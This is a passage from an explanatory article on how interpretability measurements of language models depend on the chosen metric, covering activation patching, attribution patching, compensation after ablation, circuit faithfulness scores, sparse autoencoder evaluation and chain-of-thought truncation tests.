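With a replaced subject, the last subject token appears more than four times as important as the middle ones in probability, but only slightly more important in logit difference. With noise, the middle tokens appear more important than the last in logit difference. The claim that the last subject token dominates is therefore much weaker on the logit scale. The shape of the probability curve could explain why the two measures differ, if each middle token restores a little evidence and the last token restores enough to leave the curve's flat region. Zhang and Nanda did not test this explanation, but they found a similar dependence on the measure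 with other window sizes and in the larger GPT-J.

The corruption method also mattered. At the last subject token, the peak in the middle layers was two to five times as high with noise as with a replaced subject. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks the model's normal mechanisms. On clean IOI sentences, the name movers gave the correct name 58% of their attention on average. With noise, they gave 26% to the correct name and 21% to the other one. When the names were swapped instead, they attended to the other name. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words where possible, even though this left less headroom in probability.

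Patching a window of layers together also gave larger effects than patching the same layers separately and adding up the results. When the inputs were corrupted with noise and effects were measured in probability, the peak was 1.4 to 1.75 times as high. Compression can produce such an excess, as in the two-component example, but it doesn't fully explain this one, because the excess was typically at least 20% whichever measure was used. The layers may also do something jointly that none of them does alone.

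### Saturation in late layers and answers that don't flip

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the ceiling effect with GPT-2 medium and the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". As they patch successive layers, the rank of the correct answer jumps around layer 15, where the answer overtakes its last competitors. Around layer 17, a modest rise in the logit difference produces a jump in probability. Log probability saturates after layer 17 and probability after layer 18, although the model's confidence can still increase. Someone who looked only at rank would pick out layer 15, or layer 17 if they looked only at probability, and in either case could miss what later layers contribute.

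A single patch can also have a large effect without changing the answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, patched individual directions in GPT-2 small's activations, meaning particular weighted combinations of many activations. On IOI, they tried to make the model switch to the wrong name. Their main measure was the fractional logit-difference decrease:

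decrease = 1 − (logit difference after patching / logit difference before patching)

A value of 0% means no change, 100% means the model gives both names equal probability, and values above 100% mean it gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. Another measure was the share of patches after which the model predicted the wrong name.

| What they patched | Average decrease | Answers flipped |
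|---|---|---|
| One direction in the MLP of layer 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The whole MLP of layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The average logit difference before patching was about 3.5, so a 46.7% decrease leaves about 1.9, which is normally enough to keep the same answer. Makelov and colleagues prefer the fractional decrease because models often spread a signal over several components. Three components with this effect would together flip the answer reliably, but each would look almost irrelevant if judged by the share of answers it flips alone.

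However, the 46.7% effect was misleading, because patching the whole MLP slightly helped the model give the right answer. The patched direction combined a part that differs between prompts but cannot influence the output with a part that can influence the output but normally hardly varies. Patching this direction used the variation in the first part to activate the second. When Makelov and colleagues patched only the part that can influence the output, the effect was 13.5%. A measure with more headroom makes small effects visible, including artefacts of the intervention.

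### Saturated attention in gradient approximations

A large model can have billions of components to patch, each of which needs its own run. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once with gradients:

estimated effect = (new activation − old activation) × gradient of the output at the old activation

When an activation consists of many numbers, the estimate is the sum of the products. Computing it takes two ordinary runs and one gradient computation per pair of prompts. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) found that the estimate can miss some of the most important components.

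One reason is saturation inside the attention heads. A head scores each token it could attend to by comparing that token's key with the current token's query, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights. If a head chooses between two tokens whose scores differ by 7, the higher-scoring one gets 99.9% of its attention. If patching that token's key changes the difference to −1, its weight falls by 73 percentage points, to 27%. The gradient at the starting point predicts a fall of only 0.7 points, a hundredth of the true change.

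Switching to the logit difference doesn't fix this, because the flat curve is in the middle of the model. Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key, and use gradients only for the rest of the model. This takes less compute than two additional runs. In a test on Pythia-12B, this change accounted for most of the improvement in finding important attention components.

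A second reason is that a component may raise the answer's score directly but lower it through later components. If the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating one can make the estimated total far too small. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

Researchers can patch a component and run the model to check whether a low estimate missed a real effect. Doing this for every component takes too much compute, so Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the components with low estimates. They use the results to calculate an upper confidence limit on how large a missed effect could be.

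*EAP-GP* (2025) replaces the straight path of integrated gradients with one that adjusts to the model, to avoid saturated regions when scoring connections between components. Even an actual patch tests only the change the experimenter makes. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a small attention weight α becomes large only once its score changes by about ln(1/α), which is 6.9 for a weight of 0.001. A patch that changes the score by less may have no visible effect, even if a larger change in the same head would have one.

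### Components that compensate for an ablation

An ablation can also have little effect because the rest of the model compensates for it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts. They compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the answer's logit while everything else stays fixed. The total effect is the change in the logit when they ablate the layer and let all later layers respond.

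For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation can also disrupt later layers. In one example, when McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention heads in layer 18, those in layer 20 increased their contribution. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit.

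If a layer contributes 3 logits to the logit difference and later layers restore 70% of that when it is ablated, the difference falls by only 0.9. From a starting difference of 6, the probability falls from 99.75% to 99.39%, which is easy to dismiss. Measuring in logits avoids the compression of probabilities near 100%, but the 0.9 drop still understates the layer's contribution because later layers compensate for the ablation.

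Researchers can detect compensation by measuring each later component's direct effect before and after the ablation and adding up the changes. Patching in the other direction can also help. Heimersheim and Nanda compare a component and its backup to an OR gate, where either input is enough. Corrupting one input of an OR gate in a clean run doesn't change the output, but restoring one in a corrupted run recovers the answer. An AND gate behaves the opposite way, so researchers need to patch in both directions.

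Another method is to remove the suspected main components first and then test the others. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) did this on IOI. In intact GPT-2 small, a known backup name mover adds only 0.07 to the logit difference. After the main name movers are removed, it adds 0.21, while the contribution of a randomly chosen head stays near zero.

Backups are only one source of compensation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) attributes part of it to LayerNorm, a step that rescales the residual stream. If an ablation makes the stream smaller, LayerNorm scales up what remains. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much of the apparent repair is opposition that already exists in the intact model. If one head adds 3 logits and another responds by subtracting 2, removing the first also removes the response, so the net loss is only 1 logit even though no dormant component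 has taken over.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found both processes in Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten retrieval heads one by one, the backup response grew and the suppression by opposing heads fell towards zero. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected later heads separated the two processes. The opposing heads again suppressed the answer less, but the backup heads did not contribute more.

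Components also oppose each other without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. A layer's direct effect in these models may therefore overstate its final contribution. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so results on its compensation may not apply to newer models.

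A component that plays no part in a task should have no direct or total effect in either direction, trigger no response in later components, and still have no effect when suspected backups are removed. Measuring the direct effect alone is not enough, because a component at an earlier token can only affect the answer through other components. Even a component that passes all these checks may matter if what it processes is the same in both prompts. On IOI, the logit difference detected one of the three name movers when Zhang and Nanda changed the second mention of the repeated name. Almost all their methods detected all three when they changed the names at their first mention.

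### When the logit difference misleads

The logit difference compares only the answers the experimenter has chosen, so it can stay the same when a patch makes the model give some other answer. Kramár and colleagues also note that the result depends on which wrong answer is chosen, and that this choice may be arbitrary when several continuations are plausible. They used log probability for their main results.

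A patch can even score well by damaging the model. In the "Paris" and "Rome" example, the corrupted logit difference was −3 and the clean one was 3. If a patch destroys all knowledge of the landmark and leaves the two cities equally likely, the difference is 0 and the normalised effect is 50%. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the logit or log probability of each answer separately, to see whether the right answer rose or the wrong one fell.

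The logit difference can also grow long after accuracy has stopped improving. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) followed the language model Olmo 7B through training on a simple multiple-choice task about colours. Accuracy rose from near chance to near 100% between training steps 80,000 and 100,000. The gap between the logits of the answer letters continued to widen well after that, as the model became more confident in answers that were already right. Raw logits have the further problem that they can rise without changing the probabilities, as they did for all tokens in the last layer of a related Olmo model.

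Wiegreffe and colleagues report both logits and probabilities. Logits show which components lower an answer's score. Probabilities measure an answer relative to the whole vocabulary and are easier to compare between models with different logit scales.

More recent studies also tend to combine measures. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) records whether the correct option becomes the top choice and how its logit changes relative to the average logit of the four options. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares the logit of the original answer with the average logit of nine alternatives, and reports how often the first output token changes. *Beyond Patching* (2026) adds the difference between the two answers' probabilities, because logits can mislead when other tokens have much of the probability. This difference lies between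 −1 and 1, so it reintroduces the compression at both ends.

*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) excludes pairs of prompts that the model barely distinguishes, to avoid small denominators in the normalised effect. In one experiment, this left 229 of 256 pairs. The exclusion stabilises the scores, but they describe only pairs that the model clearly distinguishes.

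## Circuits and sparse autoencoders scored by the share of performance they recover

After ablating everything outside a circuit, researchers usually express the performance that remains as a recovered share:

recovered share = (C − E) / (M − E)

C is the circuit's performance, M is the full model's, and E is the performance of the empty circuit, a model with every component ablated. E and M are the score's anchors, the values that set its 0% and 100% points. On IOI, the performance measure is usually the average logit difference between the two names. If this difference is 3.5 for the full model, 0 for the empty circuit and 3.1 for the circuit, the recovered share is 89%.

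When M is close to E, the score is unstable because its denominator, M − E, is small. Suppose a weak model has a logit difference of 0.2 and its empty circuit has 0.1. A circuit with a logit difference of 0.3 then scores 200%, and a circuit with 0 scores −100%. For the strong model, the same gap of 0.3 logits between two circuits would change the score by only 9 percentage points.

If M is below E, the score also changes direction. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of −1 on a prompt it gets wrong, and E is 0.5. A circuit with −2.5, which is more wrong than the model, scores 200%, while a circuit with 2, which gives the right answer, scores −100%. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, met this problem in a non-transformer language model. They use the model's result on a corrupted prompt as the lower anchor, take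 the absolute value of the denominator, and replace it with 1 if it is zero. In the example, the circuit with the right answer now scores 100%, but the full model itself scores −100%. The correction makes the score reward circuits for solving the task rather than for matching the model.

A very low E is also a problem because it makes M − E so large that even a poor explanation can score close to 100%. This matters most for sparse autoencoders.

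### How the ablation changes the score

Wang, Variengien and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. They divided C by M, which is the same formula with E set to zero. This is reasonable for IOI because a model with no information about the names should favour neither on average.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit with other ablations and got scores above 100% and below 0%. The scores fell when they ablated with activations from a single sentence instead of the original averages, and when they ablated every token position, including those where a component is supposed to matter in the circuit. The scores rose when they computed the averages from more sentences, and when the prompt mentioned the repeated name first.

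Another choice is whether to ablate components or connections. Ablating a component changes what it sends to all later components, while ablating a connection changes what it sends to only one of them. The IOI circuit is a hypothesis about connections at specific token positions, so the closest test of it is to ablate exactly the connections it leaves out. The median score on that test was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit separated the two names more strongly than the full model did. This can happen when an ablation removes components that work against the right answer.

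This choice can have a much larger effect in other experiments. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task. The model reads five words, a target word, ten other words and the first five again, and must then produce the target. One version of the test kept all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit contained any of them. This raised circuit accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the connections in the circuit. However, this version tests a much larger circuit than the one the researchers propose.

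Miller and colleagues also show that the correct circuit depends on the kind of ablation. They used tiny transformers that other researchers had compiled from known programs rather than trained. In one of these models, which computes the share of characters so far that are "x", one connection carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing its activation with one from another input therefore changes nothing, so the circuit doesn't need the connection. If the activation is replaced with zero instead, the position information is lost, so the connection belongs in the circuit. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had appeared to make mistakes on these models because researchers had used one kind of ablation to find the circuits and another to define the correct answer. When both used the same kind, all three methods found the correct circuit perfectly.

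On IOI, zero ablation removes even the information that the next word should be a name. Replacing activations with their average over similar sentences keeps that information, so it tests only the choice between the names. Both methods are valid, but they set different values of E and measure different things, so recovered shares are comparable only if they come from the same ablation.

The score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after dividing. Wang, Variengien and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts before dividing. Miller and colleagues computed a percentage for each prompt and averaged those, which gave a substantially higher result because a few ratios with small denominators can dominate the average. Several prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. If the full model is almost undecided between the names, with a logit difference of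 0.005, a circuit with a logit difference of 1 scores 20,000%, even though it is off by only about one logit.

Scores varied widely even without the extreme prompts, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points. A circuit can therefore match the model's average performance while scoring well above the model on some prompts and well below it on others. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases along with the average.

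### Scoring circuits at many sizes

Researchers can nearly always raise the recovered share by adding more components, since a circuit that contains the whole model scores 100%. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore score each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. They fix the tasks and the alternative inputs that supply the ablation values, and use the recovered share f with an empty circuit as the lower anchor. Two summary scores come from plotting f against circuit size:

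CPR = area under the curve of f

CMD = area between the curve and the line f = 1, which is the area under |1 − f|

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for methods that find components that help with the task, and it keeps rising when a circuit outperforms the full model. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is best at 0, and it counts circuits that recover 80% and 120% of the full model's performance as equally far from the model. Using both measures separates solving the task (CPR) from matching the model (CMD), two aims that the correction by Ensign and Garriga-Alonso mixed.

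As a check, Mueller and colleagues built circuits from randomly ranked connections. These circuits had CMDs between 0.68 and 0.75. A method that recovers nothing at any size below the full model would score about 0.75, because CMD is calculated by connecting neighbouring sizes with straight lines. Random circuits therefore recover almost nothing, which gives the scale a useful floor. EAP-IG, the method with the best average, scored between 0.00 and 0.22. It ranks connections by approximating their patching effects with gradients averaged along a path, as in integrated gradients.

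CMD is less informative near zero, because half of the range of sizes lies between circuits with 50% of the connections and the full model, where most methods do well. If a method matched the model perfectly at nine sizes but recovered nothing with 1% of the connections, which is small enough that someone might hope to read the circuit, its CMD would be 0.0075, which rounds to 0.01. Several methods score between 0.00 and 0.04 on IOI and arithmetic, and the curve is more informative than the area for differences that small.

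Mueller and colleagues say that a model should generally perform a task well for an analysis of its mechanism to be meaningful. They report circuit scores for GPT-2 small only on IOI, where its accuracy is 92%, compared with 0% to 10% on the benchmark's other tasks.

### Circuits in models that have not learned the task

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, deliberately chose tasks that a model does badly at first. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of mathematical problem and used EAP-IG to extract circuits containing 5% of the model's connections before, during and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the model solved 47% of additions and subtractions with numbers up to 100, and 16% to 40% of the problems in the other four tasks. After full fine-tuning, it solved 91% to 100%.

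Circuit faithfulness hardly reflected this improvement. It was already 77.5% for addition and subtraction before training, and over 80% for the other four tasks. On a harder version with numbers up to 500, the untrained model solved only 9.9% of the problems, but faithfulness was still above 70%. Wang, Hu and colleagues conclude that researchers can find highly faithful circuits whatever the model's performance.

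Their formula makes this conclusion less secure, because it has no empty circuit:

faithfulness = 1 − |M − C| / M

If the full model scores 0.20 on a performance measure and the empty circuit scores 0.16, this formula gives the empty circuit a faithfulness of 80%, although its recovered share is zero. A weak model is especially likely to score close to its empty circuit. Without E, a faithfulness of 77.5% could mean either that the circuit contains most of the relevant computation or that there was little performance to recover.

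Wang, Hu and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the early circuits are real. First, they altered between 10% and 90% of the problems, for instance by changing 7 + 12 to 7 + 15, and extracted the circuits again. The pre-trained model's circuits kept far more of their connections than those of a randomly initialised model. This shows that pre-training creates stable structure, but that structure could be reading the numbers and producing an answer of plausible size without getting the sum right. Second, they fine-tuned the model again with extra trainable parameters in the five layers whose connections had changed most. On sums with numbers up to 300, it reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 77.5% when the extra parameters went into five random layers. Comparing early and late circuits is therefore informative, whatever their faithfulness scores mean.

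An accuracy of 40% is also well above the floor for questions with a numerical answer, since a random number would almost never be right, so the early circuits for the easier tasks may contain some arithmetic. But if the model gets nine out of ten problems wrong, its circuit mostly describes how it produces wrong answers. The study found that connections changed two to three times as much as components during fine-tuning, and some of that change may come from the model going from failing at a task to solving it.

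Ablation can also push a capable model down to the floor. Makou and colleagues tested whether models copy rare and common words with different circuits. They added the connections found only in the circuit for one frequency range to the connections shared by all the circuits, and measured the gain in accuracy. When they replaced ablated activations with activations from another input, the gain was 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points larger for words from the same range than for other words. With zero ablation, this difference shrank to at most 1.2 points in every model.

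Makou and colleagues point out that zero ablation brought the larger models' accuracy near chance, where differences are compressed, so the second result is weaker evidence against specialised circuits than it appears. They therefore tried mean ablation, which left circuit accuracies between 14% and 68%, but the advantage was still not statistically significant in any model. This result is stronger evidence because the accuracies had room to differ.

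### Whether circuits reproduce the model's errors

Near the ceiling, when a model is almost always right, it is hard to tell a circuit that works like the model from one that merely solves the task, because the two differ mainly on the model's errors. Those errors are rare on IOI.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, generated 100,000 prompts, of which GPT-2 small got 884 wrong by ranking the repeated name above the correct one. They measured how often each circuit's answer matched the model's, separately for prompts the model got right and prompts it got wrong. The table gives their results with mean ablation, including those for the manual circuit by Wang, Variengien and colleagues and three circuits from automated methods. ACDC removes connections one at a time if doing so hardly changes the output, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. The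 last column is the average of the two agreement rates, weighted by the number of prompts in each group.

| Circuit | Recovered share | Agreement on correct answers | Agreement on errors | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 96% | 99.5% | 15.2% | 98.8% |
| ACDC | 117% | 97.3% | 11.8% | 96.5% |
| EAP-IG | 99% | 99.1% | 41.7% | 98.6% |
| Edge Pruning | 149% | 98.3% | 11.4% | 97.5% |
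| Rule: always give the right name | – | 100% | 0% | 99.1% |

The manual circuit recovers 95.6% of the logit difference and agrees with the model on 98.8% of all prompts (all but about 1,250). A rule that always gives the right name agrees with the model on 99.1% (all but 884), because the model gives the right name that often. The rule does not explain how the model works, but its overall agreement is higher than that of all four circuits.

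Agreement on errors does separate the circuits from the rule. The manual circuit matches the model on 15.2% of its 884 errors (95% confidence interval about 13% to 18%), whereas choosing at random between the two names would match half. The circuit gives the right name for the other 85%, and its overall accuracy works out to about 99.4%, slightly higher than that of the model it is meant to explain.

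The automated methods could have done better, because all three select circuits to match the model's entire output distribution, without using the correct answers. But the model erred on only 135 of the 13,000 prompts used to find the circuits, so errors contributed little to the average that the methods minimise. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight in ACDC, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

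A recovered share near 100% can be misleading even when the model's performance is well below the ceiling. Zhang and colleagues also tested a small four-layer model that completes a Python function's documentation by choosing the next argument from 14 candidates, and is wrong on 35% of the prompts. The manual circuit for this task recovers 102% of the model's performance but matches 62.5% of its answers (77.1% of the correct ones and 35.8% of the errors). A rule that always gives the correct answer would match 64.6%. An EAP-IG circuit recovers only 65% of the performance but matches 66.9% of the answers. The recovered share compares averages, so it can be near 100% even when a circuit is too confident on some prompts and wrong on others.

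### Close calls, repairs and tasks without enough errors

A circuit can agree poorly with the model on errors even when the two differ only slightly. A model that is usually right tends to be wrong when its top answers have nearly equal scores, so a small difference between the circuit and the model is enough to change the answer. Most correct answers have a wide margin, so the same difference does not change them.

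Zhang and colleagues tested this by pairing each error with a correct answer that had the same gap between the model's two highest logits, to within 0.1. They found pairs for 805 of the 884 errors. On these pairs, the manual circuit matched 94.9% of the correct answers and 14.8% of the errors, so small logit gaps explain very little of its failure. They explain more of EAP-IG's failure, because the difference between the two rates fell from 57 to 40 percentage points.

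The same check changed the conclusion on a set of difficult school science questions. A circuit with 2% of Llama 3.1 8B's connections matched 80.0% of all correct answers and 54.9% of the errors. Among correct answers with margins like those of the errors, it matched 46.7%. The circuit was therefore no worse at reproducing errors than at reproducing equally uncertain correct answers, and the gap between 80.0% and 54.9% reflected the model's confidence.

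Zhang and colleagues looked for the parts missing from the manual IOI circuit. They searched for attention heads at particular token positions that would restore the model's errors without changing too many correct answers, and added 63 of these combinations. On 26,000 new prompts, where the model made 225 errors, agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Overall agreement barely changed despite the large improvement on errors, because the repaired circuit matched 137 more errors but 106 fewer correct answers. It rose from 98.6% to 98.7%, still below the 99.1% scored by the rule that always gives the right name.

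A circuit can also match more errors by making more mistakes. When activations from another sentence are used instead of averages, the original manual circuit matches 40.6% of the errors but only about 91% of the correct answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the repaired circuit, which matches 75% of the errors, with two controls. In the first, adding similar but randomly chosen combinations brought agreement on errors to between 17% and 41%. In the second, they shifted the original circuit's output towards the repeated name until it matched as many correct answers as the repaired circuit, and it then matched 20% of the errors.

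Some of the recovered errors can be explained by the influence of the object word, such as "bone" in a prompt that ends with "gave a bone to". This word affects heads that normally stop the model from copying the repeated name. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the information from the object word with that from "snack", the repaired circuit switched to the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. The manual circuit leaves this influence out, but the omission would go unnoticed on most prompts because the model gets the answer right anyway.

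This test works only if the model makes errors, and some strong models make very few. Zhang and colleagues left out two of MIB's tasks, addition and a synthetic multiple-choice test, because the models made only seven and five errors, respectively, on the public test questions. Even if a circuit reproduced all five errors, researchers could conclude with 95% confidence only that it reproduces more than about 55% of such errors in general. Zhang and colleagues also left out a task in which GPT-2 small completes a span of years, because an earlier study had reported that the model's top answer was always correct. For such tasks, researchers need harder prompts or a measure that uses the model's confidence, because agreement on the answers cannot distinguish the circuit from a rule that always gives the right answer.

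### Loss recovered by sparse autoencoders

Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs can be hard to interpret because one component often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to split a layer's activations into simpler features. It is a small network, trained separately from the language model, with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of numbers called latents, nearly all of them zero. The decoder gives each latent z_j a direction d_j and adds the active ones up:

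reconstruction of x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + ... + a constant vector

Training makes the reconstruction as close to x as possible while keeping few latents active. Researchers hope that each latent will then correspond to one concept.

To check whether the reconstruction keeps what the model needs, they put it in place of the original activations and let the model continue. They measure the model's loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next. Lower is better. The usual score has the form of the recovered share, with the signs reversed:

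loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

The lower anchor is the loss after setting the activations to zero. In the residual stream, this removes everything the earlier layers computed about the text, including which words it contains, and gives the later layers an input unlike any in training. The loss becomes very high, so the score's denominator is large and almost any reconstruction scores well.

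Suppose the original loss is 2, the loss with zeros is 12 and the loss with the reconstruction is 2.5. Loss recovered is then 95%. The same SAE would score 90% if the lower anchor were a loss of 7, and 50% if the anchor were a much smaller language model with a loss of 3. The score falls because the SAE is being compared with a stronger baseline, not because its reconstruction is any worse.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2024) demonstrates the problem with a 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4. The SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to a baseline that replaced the activations with zeros. But with the SAE's reconstruction inserted, GPT-4 had the same loss that a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute would have.

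Both numbers can describe the same SAE because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If replacing the activations with zeros raised the loss by 10, the missing 1.8% would be a difference of 0.18, and developers may need much more compute to lower a good model's loss by that much. Gao and colleagues consider training compute the more natural scale, but using it requires losses from similar models of different sizes, which outside researchers often don't have. Two models with the same loss can also make different errors, so the conversion measures how much performance is lost with the SAE but doesn't identify which abilities are affected.

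### Comparing sparse autoencoders with simpler features

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee meaningful features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large SAE with a separate latent for every possible activation could reconstruct each one perfectly using a single active latent. Its loss recovered would be 100%, but its latents would be a lookup table. Comparing an SAE's features with ones we have no reason to think are meaningful can therefore be more informative than a score close to 100%.

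In 2025, Mueller and colleagues compared SAE latents with plain neurons (the individual numbers in an activation vector). They used interchange interventions and counted how often the model's answer after a swap matched the prediction. When they looked for the features that store the answer to easy science questions, the predictions were right, averaged over layers, 82% of the time for neurons and 70% for SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B, and 85% and 74% in Llama 3.1 8B. For the carried digit in two-digit addition, the figures were 33% and 32% in Gemma, and 47% and 38% in Llama.

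SAE latents were no better than neurons and often worse. In the best layer for the science answers, neurons reached 99% and 100%, so no method could do noticeably better there. But the scores averaged over layers and the scores on the addition task were far from the ceiling, and the latents had no advantage there either. Mueller and colleagues kept only inputs that the model answers correctly, which itself affects scores.

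*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with baselines in which part of the SAE stayed at or near its random starting values. One baseline froze the decoder, so the feature directions were random. Another froze the encoder, which largely fixed when each latent would respond. A third let the feature directions change but kept their cosine similarity to the random start at 0.8 or above.

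The table gives the scores that Korznikov and colleagues highlight for their baselines and for fully trained SAEs. Explained variance measures reconstruction quality and is another recovered share, with 0 for always predicting the average activation and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. Sparse probing tests how well individual latents correspond to concepts such as sentiment, and causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact without affecting others. The last column divides the fully trained SAE's gain over the baseline by the gain that a perfect score of 1 would give.

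| Measure | Random baseline | Fully trained | Share of headroom covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 | 29% |
| Automated interpretability rating | 0.87 | 0.90 | 23% |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 | 10% |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 | −4% |

An interpretability rating of 0.90 is only slightly better than a baseline's 0.87. The shares in the last column may be somewhat too low, because a perfect score may be impossible on some of these measures.

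The baselines are also less random than their name suggests. When the decoder is frozen, the encoder still learns which of the random directions to use for each activation, and when the encoder is frozen, the decoder still learns. In the third baseline, a direction can turn 37 degrees from its starting point, which leaves a cosine similarity of 0.8. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature, but after a turn of 37 degrees its similarity to that feature can be 0.6. The third baseline can therefore learn a good deal about real features. Its high scores show that SAEs can do well on these tests without moving far from their starting directions, but they don't show that random features do just as well.

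The clearest evidence comes from artificial data whose true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 features active at a time, and trained four types of SAE on them. They counted a feature as found if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but three found between 7% and 9% of the features, mostly the most common ones, while the fourth found 43%.

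## Whether the written reasoning changes the answer

A chain of thought is text, so researchers can edit it without access to a model's activations. Lanham and colleagues applied their truncation and planted-mistake tests to a dialogue assistant with 175 billion parameters, using eight multiple-choice tasks. The model wrote 100 chains of thought for each question, and 89% of them were three to six sentences long.

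The truncation test cuts the reasoning short and checks whether the answer still matches the one given after the complete reasoning. The match rate is plotted against the share of reasoning kept, and the score is the area over this curve (AOC). The AOC is roughly the share of answers that differ from the final one, averaged over the truncation points. For example, if four-sentence chains give a different answer 50%, 40%, 25%, 10% and 0% of the time after zero to four sentences, the AOC is 0.25.

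In the mistake test, a second language model writes the mistake. One question states that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four, so the correct share with at least four is 7.2%. When the planted mistake changes 24% to 20%, the tested model calculates 6%, which is not among the options, and chooses 4.67%. The AOC is again the average share of changed answers, taken over the positions of the mistake.

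| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AOC, truncation | AOC, mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
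| ARC, Challenge (school science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC, Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Lanham and colleagues interpret a high AOC as a sign that the reasoning is less post-hoc and therefore more faithful. On this interpretation, the model relies heavily on its reasoning for AQuA and hardly at all for the school science questions. The researchers were surprised that AOC was only weakly related to how much the reasoning improved accuracy. LogiQA has the second-highest AOC, although reasoning raises accuracy on it by only one point.

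### How much room accuracy leaves

The AOC correlates much more strongly with accuracy without reasoning than with the accuracy gain. Across the eight tasks, its correlation with accuracy without reasoning is −0.94 for truncation and −0.95 for planted mistakes. Leaving out AQuA, the most extreme task, hardly changes the truncation figure, but it lowers the correlation between the truncation score and the accuracy gain from 0.72 to −0.10.

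Part of this relation is arithmetic. If a model gives two different answers to the same question, at least one of them is wrong. Let a be its accuracy without reasoning and b its accuracy with reasoning. The first answer is wrong on a share 1 − a of the questions and the second on a share 1 − b, so

share of answers that differ ≤ (1 − a) + (1 − b) = 2 − a − b

*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves the same inequality for the disagreement between two separately trained models. It adds that accuracy doesn't determine how much they disagree, since two inaccurate models can agree on every question.

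On ARC (Easy), the model is wrong on 4% of the questions with or without reasoning, so reasoning can change at most 8% of its answers. On AQuA, the limit is 2 − 0.28 − 0.43 = 1.29, or 129%, so it is no constraint. The limit applies when all the reasoning is removed. It also applies to the average over all truncation points if partial reasoning never brings accuracy below a.

| Task | Largest possible share of changed answers | Truncation AOC divided by this limit |
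|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 100% | 0.44 |
| LogiQA | 100% | 0.26 |
| TruthfulQA | 78% | 0.14 |
| HellaSwag | 63% | 0.19 |
| MMLU | 61% | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA | 34% | 0.21 |
| ARC, Challenge | 22% | 0.23 |
| ARC, Easy | 8% | 0.25 |

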